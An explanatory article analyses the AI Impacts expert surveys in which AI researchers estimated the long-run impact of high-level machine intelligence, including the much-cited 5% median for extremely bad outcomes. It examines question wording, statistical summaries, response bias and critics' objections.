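# The AI Impacts surveys on how good or bad advanced AI will be for humanity

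## What the surveys asked, and whom

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues forecast how AI will develop and affect society. Katja Grace, co-founder of the research organisation AI Impacts, led rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the first three, she and her colleagues asked how good or bad the long-run effects on humanity will be once machines can outperform people at every task. All three times, the median respondent put a 5% probability on the worst answer, "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In October 2025, AI Impacts' methodology *FAQ* still listed the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon".

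The number is short enough for a headline, and it comes from people who work on the technology rather than from its critics. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Grace herself wrote that it is "worthy of special note" when scientists give such odds of near-extinction to a project they know well, though she added that the figure "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities or something". By her account, the paper on that round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. The second round's results came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, so journalists looking for expert opinion in 2023 had a recent survey to cite. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) lists articles that cite it, including pieces in the *Economist*, *Bloomberg* and the *New York Times*, one of them under the headline "A.I. Is Being Built by People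 Who Think It Might Destroy Us". Pillay (2024), profiling Grace in *TIME* in September 2024, credited her with giving the public "some sense" of what AI researchers think about the future.

### The question

Respondents were judging high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than AI in general. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give this definition in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their 2025 journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and it had not changed since 2016. Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

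This is a demanding standard. Machines that write excellent software do not meet it if people are still better, or cheaper, at surgery or at wiring a house. But HLMI can exist before anyone has put it to much use, because the standard requires only feasibility.

For the five-outcome question, respondents had to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and consider its "overall impact" on humanity "in the long run". They divided 100% of probability among five kinds of impact. The best was "Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" and the worst was "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The three in between, "On balance good", "More or less neutral" and "On balance bad", had no examples. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* has the original wording, which the team kept in 2022 and 2023.

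Because respondents had to take the existence of HLMI as given, their answers are conditional probabilities. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 5% chance of the worst outcome if it does. The researcher's overall probability that HLMI will exist and lead to the worst outcome is then 0.6 × 5%, or 3%. The condition also excludes whatever weaker AI systems might do first, so a catastrophe that ended AI research before anyone reached HLMI would not count towards the 5%.

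Nor is there a date in the question. Someone who expects HLMI in 2100 and disaster two centuries later can put as much on the worst option as someone who is worried about the next decade. It would therefore be a mistake to read the 5% as a risk per year, or per century, or as the chance that people alive today will die because of AI. (One of the separate ESPAI questions about extinction or disempowerment does have a time limit, of 100 years.)

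The answers must add to 100%, so a respondent who wants to put ten more points on the worst of the five outcomes has to take them from the other four. Respondents can also express ambivalence that a choice between optimism and pessimism would hide. For example, a researcher can put 40% on each extreme and only 20% on everything in between.

### Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey

Grace and her colleagues adapted the question from a survey of four groups that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, conducted in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) mentions an earlier poll, in which the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual "takeover" by machines thought the risk negligible,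 and most of the others thought it substantial.

Müller and Bostrom's version already asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five options for its long-run impact. Its worst option read "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Bostrom uses "existential catastrophe" for extinction and for any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, so the phrase covers more than the example that replaced it, at least for readers who know the term. The best option had no example.

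Their HLMI was also easier to reach, because it only had to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first ESPAI round, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues say they based their definition on this one and deliberately made it more demanding.

The table gives the mean probability, in per cent, that each of Müller and Bostrom's groups gave to each outcome. Some rows' totals differ from 100 by one point because of rounding.

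| Group | Replies | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
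| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

Müller and Bostrom added the last two columns of the bottom row and reported a 31% chance that HLMI turns out bad or extremely bad. That total depends heavily on who replied. People who attended the Oxford conferences on general intelligence supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and they gave catastrophe a 24% chance. The Greek researchers and the most cited authors, whom Müller and Bostrom class as the technical groups, gave it 6% and 8%. With a different mix of the same four groups, the overall average could have been less than half as large.

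Müller and Bostrom knew that selection bias might be a problem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference and a lifelong critic of AI, refused to fill in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, to see whether their views differed, but got only three more answers, which were too few to tell. Many people in the two conference groups also knew Müller and Bostrom personally, because the two had organised or hosted the events.

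Their 18% is a mean and ESPAI's 5% is a median, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The mean and median can be far apart on a question like this, as the worked example below shows.

### The published rounds

Instead of this mixture of groups, ESPAI invited people who had published at particular venues in the year before. In 2016 and 2022 those venues were NeurIPS (called NIPS in 2016) and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. In 2023 the team brought in a wider range of AI specialties by adding three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR).

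| Round | Dates | Venues (year of publication) | Invited | Took part | Response rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June | NIPS, ICML (2015) | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | A financial reward, amount not given |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August | NeurIPS, ICML (2021) | About 4,271 | 738 | 17% | None mentioned |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR (2022) | 20,066, of which 18,459 addresses worked | 2,778 | 15% | $50 or an equivalent donation |

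The 2023 round was much larger partly because it covered more venues and partly because it invited a larger share of authors. In 2022 the team had shared its list of authors with another survey, so a random half never received an invitation to ESPAI. In 2023 the team wrote to everyone whose address it could find, which was 92% of about 21,800 names.

Grace and colleagues first offered the $50 to a random 5% of the 2023 list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. They estimated that the survey took a median of about 16 minutes, which makes $50 fairly generous. A later section discusses whether response rates of 15% to 21% are a problem.

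The respondents are experts in the sense that they have had work accepted at a competitive venue, though in 2016 the median respondent had been in the field for only six years. Grace and colleagues found that 82% of that year's respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, so some evidently worked in both.

No respondent saw the whole questionnaire, because answering it would have taken far too long. The designers gave most questions to random subsets of respondents. In 2023, for instance, each person forecast only four of 39 specific AI tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, explain that they chose what share of respondents would see each question based partly on how important they thought the question was.

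The five-outcome question was an exception, because the team assigned it to every participant in 2022 and 2023. In 2023 participants also had to answer it to continue. The evidence for 2016 is less direct. The paper on that round says only that respondents received a random subset of questions, but in the printout the five-outcome question is the only one at step 3 of 7, whereas three different blocks share step 4, so everyone who reached step 3 probably saw it.

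Every participant was assigned this question, but not all of them answered it. In 2023, 2,704 of 2,778 participants answered, compared with 559 of 738 in 2022, presumably because many people in 2022 gave up partway through the survey (only 536 reached the end). The 2022 results on this question therefore come from about three quarters of the sample that articles usually cite.

### Medians, means and net optimists

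Each respondent gives five numbers, and there is more than one way to summarize thousands of such answers. An invented survey of three researchers shows how these methods differ. All figures are percentages.

| | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 50 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Researcher B | 10 | 40 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
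| Researcher C | 5 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Median | 10 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| Mean | 21.7 | 28.3 | 20 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 100 |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. For the worst outcome, the answers are 5%, 5% and 30%, so the median is 5%. The mean is their sum divided by three, or 13.3%, and it is higher than the median only because of C's answer. If C raised that answer to 90%, the mean would rise to 33.3% and the median would stay at 5%.

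The median and the mean are useful for different purposes. The median shows a typical respondent's answer, and a few extreme answers barely change it, which helps if some of those answers are careless. The mean reflects how worried every respondent is, which matters if the worried minority might know something the others don't.

The five medians add to 80%, not 100%, because each is calculated separately and the researcher in the middle changes from one option to the next. B is in the middle on "Extremely good", A on "On balance good" and C on "More or less neutral". Nobody in the example gave the answer 10, 30, 20, 15, 5, so "the median researcher" is shorthand for five separate midpoints rather than one person's view. Means, by contrast, always add to 100% when the individual answers do.

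Another way to summarise the answers is to count net optimists and net pessimists. A net optimist gives the two good options together more probability than the two bad ones, and a net pessimist gives them less. The neutral option counts for neither side. A is a net optimist, with 80% on the good options and 10% on the bad ones, and so is B, with 50% and 20%. Both still put 5% on an outcome as bad as human extinction. C is a net pessimist, with 20% on the good options and 60% on the bad ones, but still gives 5% to the best outcome on the list.

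## How researchers divided the probability in each survey

In all three published rounds, researchers on average gave good outcomes roughly twice as much probability as bad ones. The table shows medians and means in per cent, from 355 answers in 2016, 559 in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. The 2016 medians come from Grace and colleagues' list of main findings, which leaves out the neutral option. AI Impacts published the 2016 means next to the 2022 results, and the 2023 figures come from its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

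| Outcome | 2016 median | 2022 median | 2023 median | 2016 mean | 2022 mean | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20 | 10 | 10 | 27 | 24 | 23 |
| On balance good | 25 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 26 | 29 |
| More or less neutral | – | 15 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 21 |
| On balance bad | 10 | 10 | 15 | 14 | 17 | 18 |
| Extremely bad | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 9 |

The table has no columns for 2024 because that survey's results had not appeared by May 2026. At that time, the newest post on the AI Impacts blog was still the "coming soon" FAQ of 31 October 2025.

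The median for the worst outcome was 5% in every survey, but it nearly rose to 10% in 2022. Respondents evidently like round numbers (every median in the table is a multiple of five), so a median tends to stay the same for a while and then jump. In 2022, 48% of respondents, or about 268 of 559, gave the worst outcome at least 10%. The median would have been 10% if 280 had done so, which would have taken only a dozen slightly higher answers. In 2023 the same jump would have taken more than 300 people out of 2,704, so the 5% for that year is much more secure.

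The median probability for the best outcome halved between 2016 and 2022, from 20% to 10%, while the mean fell only from 27% to 24%. Researchers became more pessimistic over those six years, but the means suggest the change was moderate. The two good options together fell from 57% to 50%, and the two bad ones rose from 23% to 31%. In 2023 the totals were 52% and 27%, about halfway back.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

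A mean of 9% on the worst outcome could come from a hundred researchers who all say 9%, or from nine who are certain of catastrophe and 91 who are certain there won't be one. Individual answers are needed to tell whether the researchers share the same uncertainty or disagree with each other.

AI Impacts has published charts of the responses for each round. Each respondent is a column of the same height, divided into coloured bands for the five outcomes. Several bands in one column mean that the respondent was unsure, and differences between columns mean that respondents disagreed. If all respondents gave the same answer, the bands would run straight across the chart. The area of each colour is proportional to the mean probability for that outcome.

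The first of these charts, in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017), has 355 columns, arranged roughly in order of optimism. That is three more than the 352 respondents in the paper on the 2016 round, so partial responses must have been counted differently. Grace says three quarters of those who agreed to take the survey reached this question.

AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) charts the 2022 responses in order of the probability given to the worst outcome. The biggest change from 2016 is at the pessimistic end, in what the post calls "the new big black bar of doom". The share of respondents who put at least 50% on the worst outcome tripled, from 3% to 9%. A quarter of the 2022 respondents gave that outcome zero probability.

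The 2023 chart, in the journal paper by Grace and colleagues, shows 800 randomly chosen answers, which also range from extremely optimistic to extremely pessimistic. But most individual columns are mixed. Of all the 2023 respondents, 64% gave some probability both to HLMI going wonderfully and to it going about as badly as human extinction.

Many optimists and pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to the opposite extreme. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents were net optimists, who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these net optimists still gave the worst outcome at least 5%. This group made up about a third of all respondents, and more than half of the 58% who gave the worst outcome at least 5%. Similarly, 59% of net pessimists gave the best outcome at least 5%.

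Respondents also disagreed widely, which a median doesn't show. In 2023, 42% of them gave the worst outcome a probability below 5%, 20% gave it at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. At most one in five therefore answered 5%, the figure newspapers attribute to the field.

A median of 5% shows little about how many researchers gave answers near 5%. In 2022 the median was 5%, but one in four respondents put the probability of the worst outcome at zero, and one in eleven put it at 50% or higher.

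In the same post, AI Impacts also warns against concluding that about 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome. The typical researcher instead gave such an outcome a 5% chance, which the post notes is much more alarming. The share of researchers expecting such an outcome was also higher than 5% in 2022, when 9% gave it at least a 50% chance.

### The fall from 2022 to 2023

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the mean for the worst outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The mean for the best outcome also fell, by one percentage point. The probability went to the three middle options, whose medians each rose by five points. Grace and colleagues describe this as a slight shift away from extreme outcomes, good or bad. "Slight" seems to me an understatement for the worst outcome, since its mean fell by about a third.

 

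The mean probably fell in large part because a smaller share of respondents were very worried. In 2022, 9% gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 50%, and their answers contributed at least 4.5 points of the 14-point mean (0.09 × 50). In 2023, only one respondent in ten gave it at least 25%. The share answering 50% or more must have shrunk, unless almost nobody answered between 25% and 50%.

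Chance is a poor explanation for the ten-point fall in the share. If both rounds were simple random samples, the margin of error on that fall would be about 4.5 points either way.

The four venues added in 2023 are a more serious candidate. Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 participants who had published at the original two, NeurIPS and ICML, had very similar opinions to the full sample. But their supporting table covers only forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones, not the five outcomes. The two groups' dates for a 50% chance of HLMI differ by about three months, although their dates for the automation of every occupation differ by six years. People who agree on when HLMI will arrive could still disagree on whether it will be a disaster, so the table is only indirect evidence that the groups had similar views on the outcomes.

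The new venues may explain some of the fall, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. About 58% of the people who opened the 2023 survey had published at NeurIPS or ICML. If their answers had not changed since 2022, they would still have given the worst outcome 14% on average, and everyone else would have had to average about 2% for the overall mean to be 9%. Likewise, only about 24% of everyone else could have given it 10% or more, half the rate among NeurIPS and ICML researchers. Such a large difference between neighbouring parts of the same field is hard to believe, particularly when their timelines match so well.

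Missing answers could also explain part of the fall. If the 179 participants who did not answer the question in 2022 were less worried than the rest, that year's figures are too high. But even if all of them had answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%, still above the 9% of the following year. Missing answers and new venues together could explain the whole fall only if the participants who did not answer saw almost no risk and the researchers from the new venues were also noticeably less worried.

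Payment is a less likely cause than it might seem, because AI Impacts usually offered money in 2022 as well, including $50 in the final round of invitations, though its main page on that survey doesn't mention this. AI Impacts notes that it did change the order and flow of the questions in 2023, and what people read just before a question can affect how they answer it.

Asking the same people twice is the best way to tell whether answers changed because researchers changed their minds or because the sample changed. AI Impacts set up such a panel in 2022 by contacting everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or a similar one from 2019, but its page on the 2022 survey gives no results from the panel. The panel would also cover only the years up to 2022, not the later decline.

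The remaining fall in the probability given to the worst result is probably, at least in part, a real change of opinion. That would be surprising, because researchers also came to expect HLMI much sooner over the same fourteen months. The date by which they gave it a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047.

### The 2019 survey

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran another survey with the same five options between the first two ESPAI rounds, mostly in the autumn of 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the results. Two of the researchers, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had also worked on the 2016 round. The team wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and again to the 352 respondents from 2016. Across both groups, 373 people answered the question about long-run impact.

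In the 2019 survey, the medians were 20% for extremely good, 27% for on balance good, 16% for neutral, 10% for on balance bad and 2% for extremely bad. All but the last were close to the 2016 figures. Since the median for extremely good was still 20% in 2019, most of its fall to 10% probably came between then and the 2022 survey.

The 2% is harder to interpret because the newly contacted authors were judging machines that met an easier standard than ESPAI's. In this survey, human-level machine intelligence meant that machines could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A respondent might well think these weaker machines less dangerous.

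A little evidence counts against that explanation. The people surveyed in 2016 got the old definition again, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the overall outlooks of the 2016 group and the new group. But only 84 of the 2016 respondents replied, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect. It also used a summary score, not the probability of the worst outcome alone.

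That score is a way of turning all five probabilities into one number. It counts "on balance good" as 1 and neutral as 0, and the 2016 result can be reproduced from the means in the table by counting the remaining options as 2, −1 and −2:

2 × 0.27 + 1 × 0.30 + 0 × 0.20 − 1 × 0.14 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.52

The 2019 score was 0.59, not significantly different (p = 0.08). The same calculation with the means from the later ESPAI surveys gives about 0.29 for 2022 and 0.39 for 2023. By this measure, researchers leaned hopeful in every survey, most in 2019 and least in 2022.

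The weights are debatable, though. They make an outcome as bad as human extinction only twice as bad as one that is "on balance bad". Someone who puts 50% on that extreme and 50% on rapid human flourishing scores 0, the same as someone who is certain that HLMI will make no difference.

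## How far the wording shapes the answers

A researcher who puts 5% on "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" may think extinction itself is much less likely than that. Extinction is only the example, and respondents had to decide for themselves what else belonged under that heading. They might have included a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or a war that destroys civilisation but leaves survivors. For anyone who did, the 5% covers those outcomes as well as extinction.

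Grace lists this among the survey's main limitations in AI Impacts' FAQ, and says that some respondents' written comments mentioned risks other than extinction. In her experience, AI researchers also tend to express more concern about other issues. She warns that calling the results a "risk of extinction" can mislead, partly because people may think of different causes for extinction than for a permanent loss of human power.

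Another part of the 2023 survey suggests what else respondents may have had in mind. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 73% did for AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. A respondent could reasonably call either result extremely bad, even though authoritarian control would leave people alive. But people may be concerned about a scenario because it is likely or because it would be terrible, so these answers don't show how much of the 5% comes from each one.

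The example may also have made some respondents too strict about what counted as "extremely bad". Extinction is close to the worst possible outcome for humanity, whereas "rapid growth in human flourishing" is a fairly modest example of an extremely good one. Someone who took extinction as the standard might have put a lasting dictatorship under "On balance bad", which respondents gave 18% on average in 2023. The 5% could therefore be too high as an estimate for extinction and too low for disasters in general.

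### Asking about extinction directly

Near the end of the survey, Grace and her colleagues asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They wrote three versions with different causes or time limits, and each respondent got one at random. The table shows the 2023 answers, with the worst of the five outcomes for comparison. The means for the three versions come from their preprint.

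| What would cause extinction or disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| *For comparison: "Extremely bad" in the five-outcome question* | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

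These questions are more specific, but they still combine extinction with disempowerment, so ESPAI has no figure for extinction alone.

Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, and suggest that most of the probability on "extremely bad" was for extinction or disempowerment rather than for other disasters. The medians support this with one exception, where the median is 10% instead of 5%. That difference is smaller than it looks, because it takes only a few more people answering 10% or above (51% of respondents instead of 47%).

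The means agree much less closely. The first version's mean of 16.2% is nearly double the 9% for "extremely bad", and a difference in who answered can't explain the gap. Almost everyone answered the five-outcome question, and a random half of them then got the first version, so that half should have averaged about 9% on the five-outcome question too.

If anything, the first version should have produced lower answers, because it covers fewer kinds of disaster and respondents did not have to assume that HLMI will exist. Respondents could give it a higher probability without contradicting themselves if they expected weaker AI to wipe out humanity before HLMI arrives, or thought that disempowerment under benevolent AI would not be so bad. But it seems unlikely that enough people held such views to add seven points to the average. The question's position may also have mattered, because by the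 end of the survey many respondents had spent time thinking about what could go wrong.

The first two versions raise a bigger problem for the survey. Extinction through loss of control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the version about loss of control got higher answers on average. Nobody saw both versions, but the groups were random samples of the same researchers, so their averages should have been consistent. The gap of 3.2 points is more than two and a half times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 means differed in the same direction, 20.5% against 15.7%, although only 162 and 149 people answered.

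Perhaps the mention of lost control gave respondents a specific scenario to imagine, which made the outcome seem more likely. Some may also have misread the question as asking how likely extinction would be *if* humans lost control, which is a higher probability.

Adding a limit of 100 years lowered the answers, as it should, but only from 16.2% to 14.4%. Researchers may expect about nine-tenths of the risk to fall within the next century, which would be useful to know because the five-outcome question has no time limit. But the drop would also be small if many respondents had paid little attention to the limit.

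### The pull towards equal shares

People who divide probability among a list of options tend to lean towards giving each option the same amount. Psychologists call this partition dependence, because the answers depend on how the possibilities are divided up. For example, people asked whether Sunday will be the hottest day of next week lean towards a probability of one half, because the choice seems to be yes or no. If they are asked which day will be the hottest, they lean towards one seventh for each day.

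Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, demonstrated the bias in the kind of exercise that analysts use to collect probabilities from experts. They suspect that people typically start from an equal split (an "ignorance prior") and then adjust it too little. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a later replication of related experiments, also supported the effect but found it more dependent on context than expected.

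ESPAI's list has five options, so an equal split would put 20% on each. If respondents lean towards an equal split, any probability they would otherwise put below 20% would rise, and very small ones would rise the most in proportion. Nobody appears to have tested this on the ESPAI question, so the effect there is inferred from experiments on other topics.

A simple model gives an idea of the possible size. In *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, the answer is a mixture of what the person believes about the event and an equal split. If *w* is the weight on the equal split, then for ESPAI's five options:

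answer = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* × 20%

A researcher who thinks the chance of the worst outcome is one in 10,000 would answer about 2% with a weight of 10%, and about 5% with a weight of 25%. A colleague who thinks the chance is one in a million would give almost the same answers. In principle, then, partition dependence could produce the surveys' entire 5% figure from beliefs close to zero.

The actual answers are evidence against such a strong pull, at least for most people. With a weight of 25%, nobody could answer less than 5%, but 42% of respondents did in 2023, and a quarter answered zero in 2022.

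The direct questions about extinction provide another check because they have only two possible outcomes. An even split would be 50%, so a pull toward it should raise a small probability more than in the five-outcome question. The means are higher, as predicted, but the first version's median stayed at 5%. If a typical respondent had put a weight of more than 10% on an even split, that alone would have raised the answer above 5%. A weight of 10% would add at most two points in the five-outcome question, leaving a real belief of about 3%. The loss-of-control version sets a looser limit, since its median of 10% would allow a weight of 20% and an addition of four points. These limits assume that the same weight applies to both kinds of question, which may be wrong.

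### Does 5% mean something far smaller?

A more radical objection is that people can't express very small probabilities as percentages at all. The best evidence comes from work related to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute described in a 2023 report. Williams, in a post written with the institute, reports 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 80 of them experts. From June to October 2022 they made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another.

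Grace and colleagues list the median probabilities that the groups gave to AI causing human extinction by 2100, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The AI experts' 3% is compatible with ESPAI's 5%, since the tournament's participants judged extinction alone, with an earlier deadline. The superforecasters' median, about an eighth of the AI experts', is harder to reconcile with ESPAI. It might be lower because superforecasters are used to working with probabilities and handle small numbers better, or because they know less about AI. Their record so far doesn't show which explanation is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term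 Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

Karger and colleagues also surveyed college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. When these people answered in percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the researchers first showed respondents the odds of other events, such as a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2) and a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), then asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, or 750,000 and 600,000 times lower.

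The follow-up changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't show which change mattered. It also doesn't show that the lower numbers are people's true beliefs. If percentages draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99, an example about lightning strikes may draw them towards one in several hundred thousand. Asking the public only for percentages doesn't give stable results either. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that US respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

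In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that ESPAI respondents meant something far smaller than they wrote. One is that a person who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is less convincing than it sounds, because people often greatly overestimate tiny quantities. *Some notes on probability judgement* (2025) reproduces YouGov data in which the median guess for the share of people with household incomes above $1 million was 10%, when the true share rounds to zero. Like anyone forecasting the long-run effects of HLMI, those respondents were guessing at something they didn't know.

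ESPAI respondents could enter any number. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) adapted the survey's first extinction question for an audience at Harvard, but offered seven ranges instead. The lowest was "Under 5%", so someone who put the chance at one in a million had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 4%.

Grace's better argument against reading 5% as a tiny number draws on the higher answers. Many respondents gave answers like 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if all of them had meant something tiny too. It would also be odd if many people truly believed the risk was above 10% and hardly anyone believed it was around 5%.

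If some respondents exaggerated a negligible risk, the mean is more reliable than the median. If the 42% of respondents who answered below 5% in 2023 believed the risk was negligible, only another 8% of respondents would have to be exaggerating for the true median to be negligible too. But even if every answer below 10% had meant zero, the mean would still have been at least about 5%, and probably higher, since many of those answers were well below 10%. For the true mean to be tiny, people who wrote 10%, 20% or 50% would also have to be wrong about their own beliefs by orders of magnitude.

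Grace also points out that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed the huge effect of the lightning examples only once, and not among people with much quantitative training. It is still unknown whether the examples would affect AI researchers as strongly. A direct test would give a random half of them the same examples and a "1-in-X" box, but none of the published ESPAI rounds included such a test.

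Her last reply is that if comparison with other rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about AI risk should give lower numbers, but they gave higher ones. On the extinction-or-disempowerment questions, the median was 9% among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue, and 5% among those who had thought "a little" or "very little". This is weak evidence, though, because worry may have led people to think about the subject, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss the same pattern in the five-outcome question.

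The replies make it unlikely that AI researchers as a group consider the risk negligible, but they don't show that a typical researcher would still answer 5% if the question were introduced differently.

### Tasks and occupations

ESPAI respondents' forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones depend on how the question is worded. Half of them gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that HLMI would exist after fixed numbers of years. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, while the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

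Respondents' views on how much society should prioritise AI safety research did not measurably change when Grace and colleagues added work on bias to the examples of such research.

The largest discrepancy is between the forecasts for HLMI and for full automation of labour. In 2023, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance only by 2116, 69 years later. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. The two definitions are almost the same, except that HLMI requires machines to outperform people at every task, while full automation requires them to do so in every occupation. Since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, the two should arrive at about the same time.

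*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post about a different survey, cites this gap as an example of how much wording can matter. One of the researchers behind that survey replied that people can reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations are equivalent, but agreed that framing always has some influence.

Only the respondents forecasting HLMI had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those forecasting full automation first considered four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have made them more cautious.

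Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. Based on their testing of the questions, they suggest that some people might have thought of physical work when considering occupations but not when considering tasks. If so, the problem also affects the five-outcome question, which uses the same definition of HLMI. Respondents who pictured software that could not wire a house or perform surgery were judging the long-run effects of a weaker technology than the one defined.

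## Whether the answers represent AI researchers and are good forecasts

About 85% of the researchers whom Grace and her colleagues invited in 2023 did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the field as a whole is less worried than the published figures suggest. Inviting more people, which brought in 2,778 replies, reduced random error but would not correct this non-response bias.

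### The critics

When the preprint on the 2023 round came out in January 2024, headline writers wrote that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Several AI researchers then criticized the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He thought many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He also objected that respondents had to assume HLMI will exist, which not every researcher takes for granted, and said that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. The assumption limits what the answers mean, but it doesn't bias them towards disaster, because someone who doubts that HLMI will exist can still put 90% on the good outcomes. Dietterich's refusal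 is more troubling than his argument, since it shows that at least one prominent sceptic stayed out of the sample because of his opinions.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction and were vague about the AI's capabilities and the timing. He is right about the mechanism and the timing, but the capabilities are less vague than he suggests, at least in the five-outcome question, which asks about HLMI, a defined term.

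Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspects that surveys like this attract people who get less email or strongly want to be heard, and therefore more junior people. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes, so having too many junior respondents would not distort that result much.

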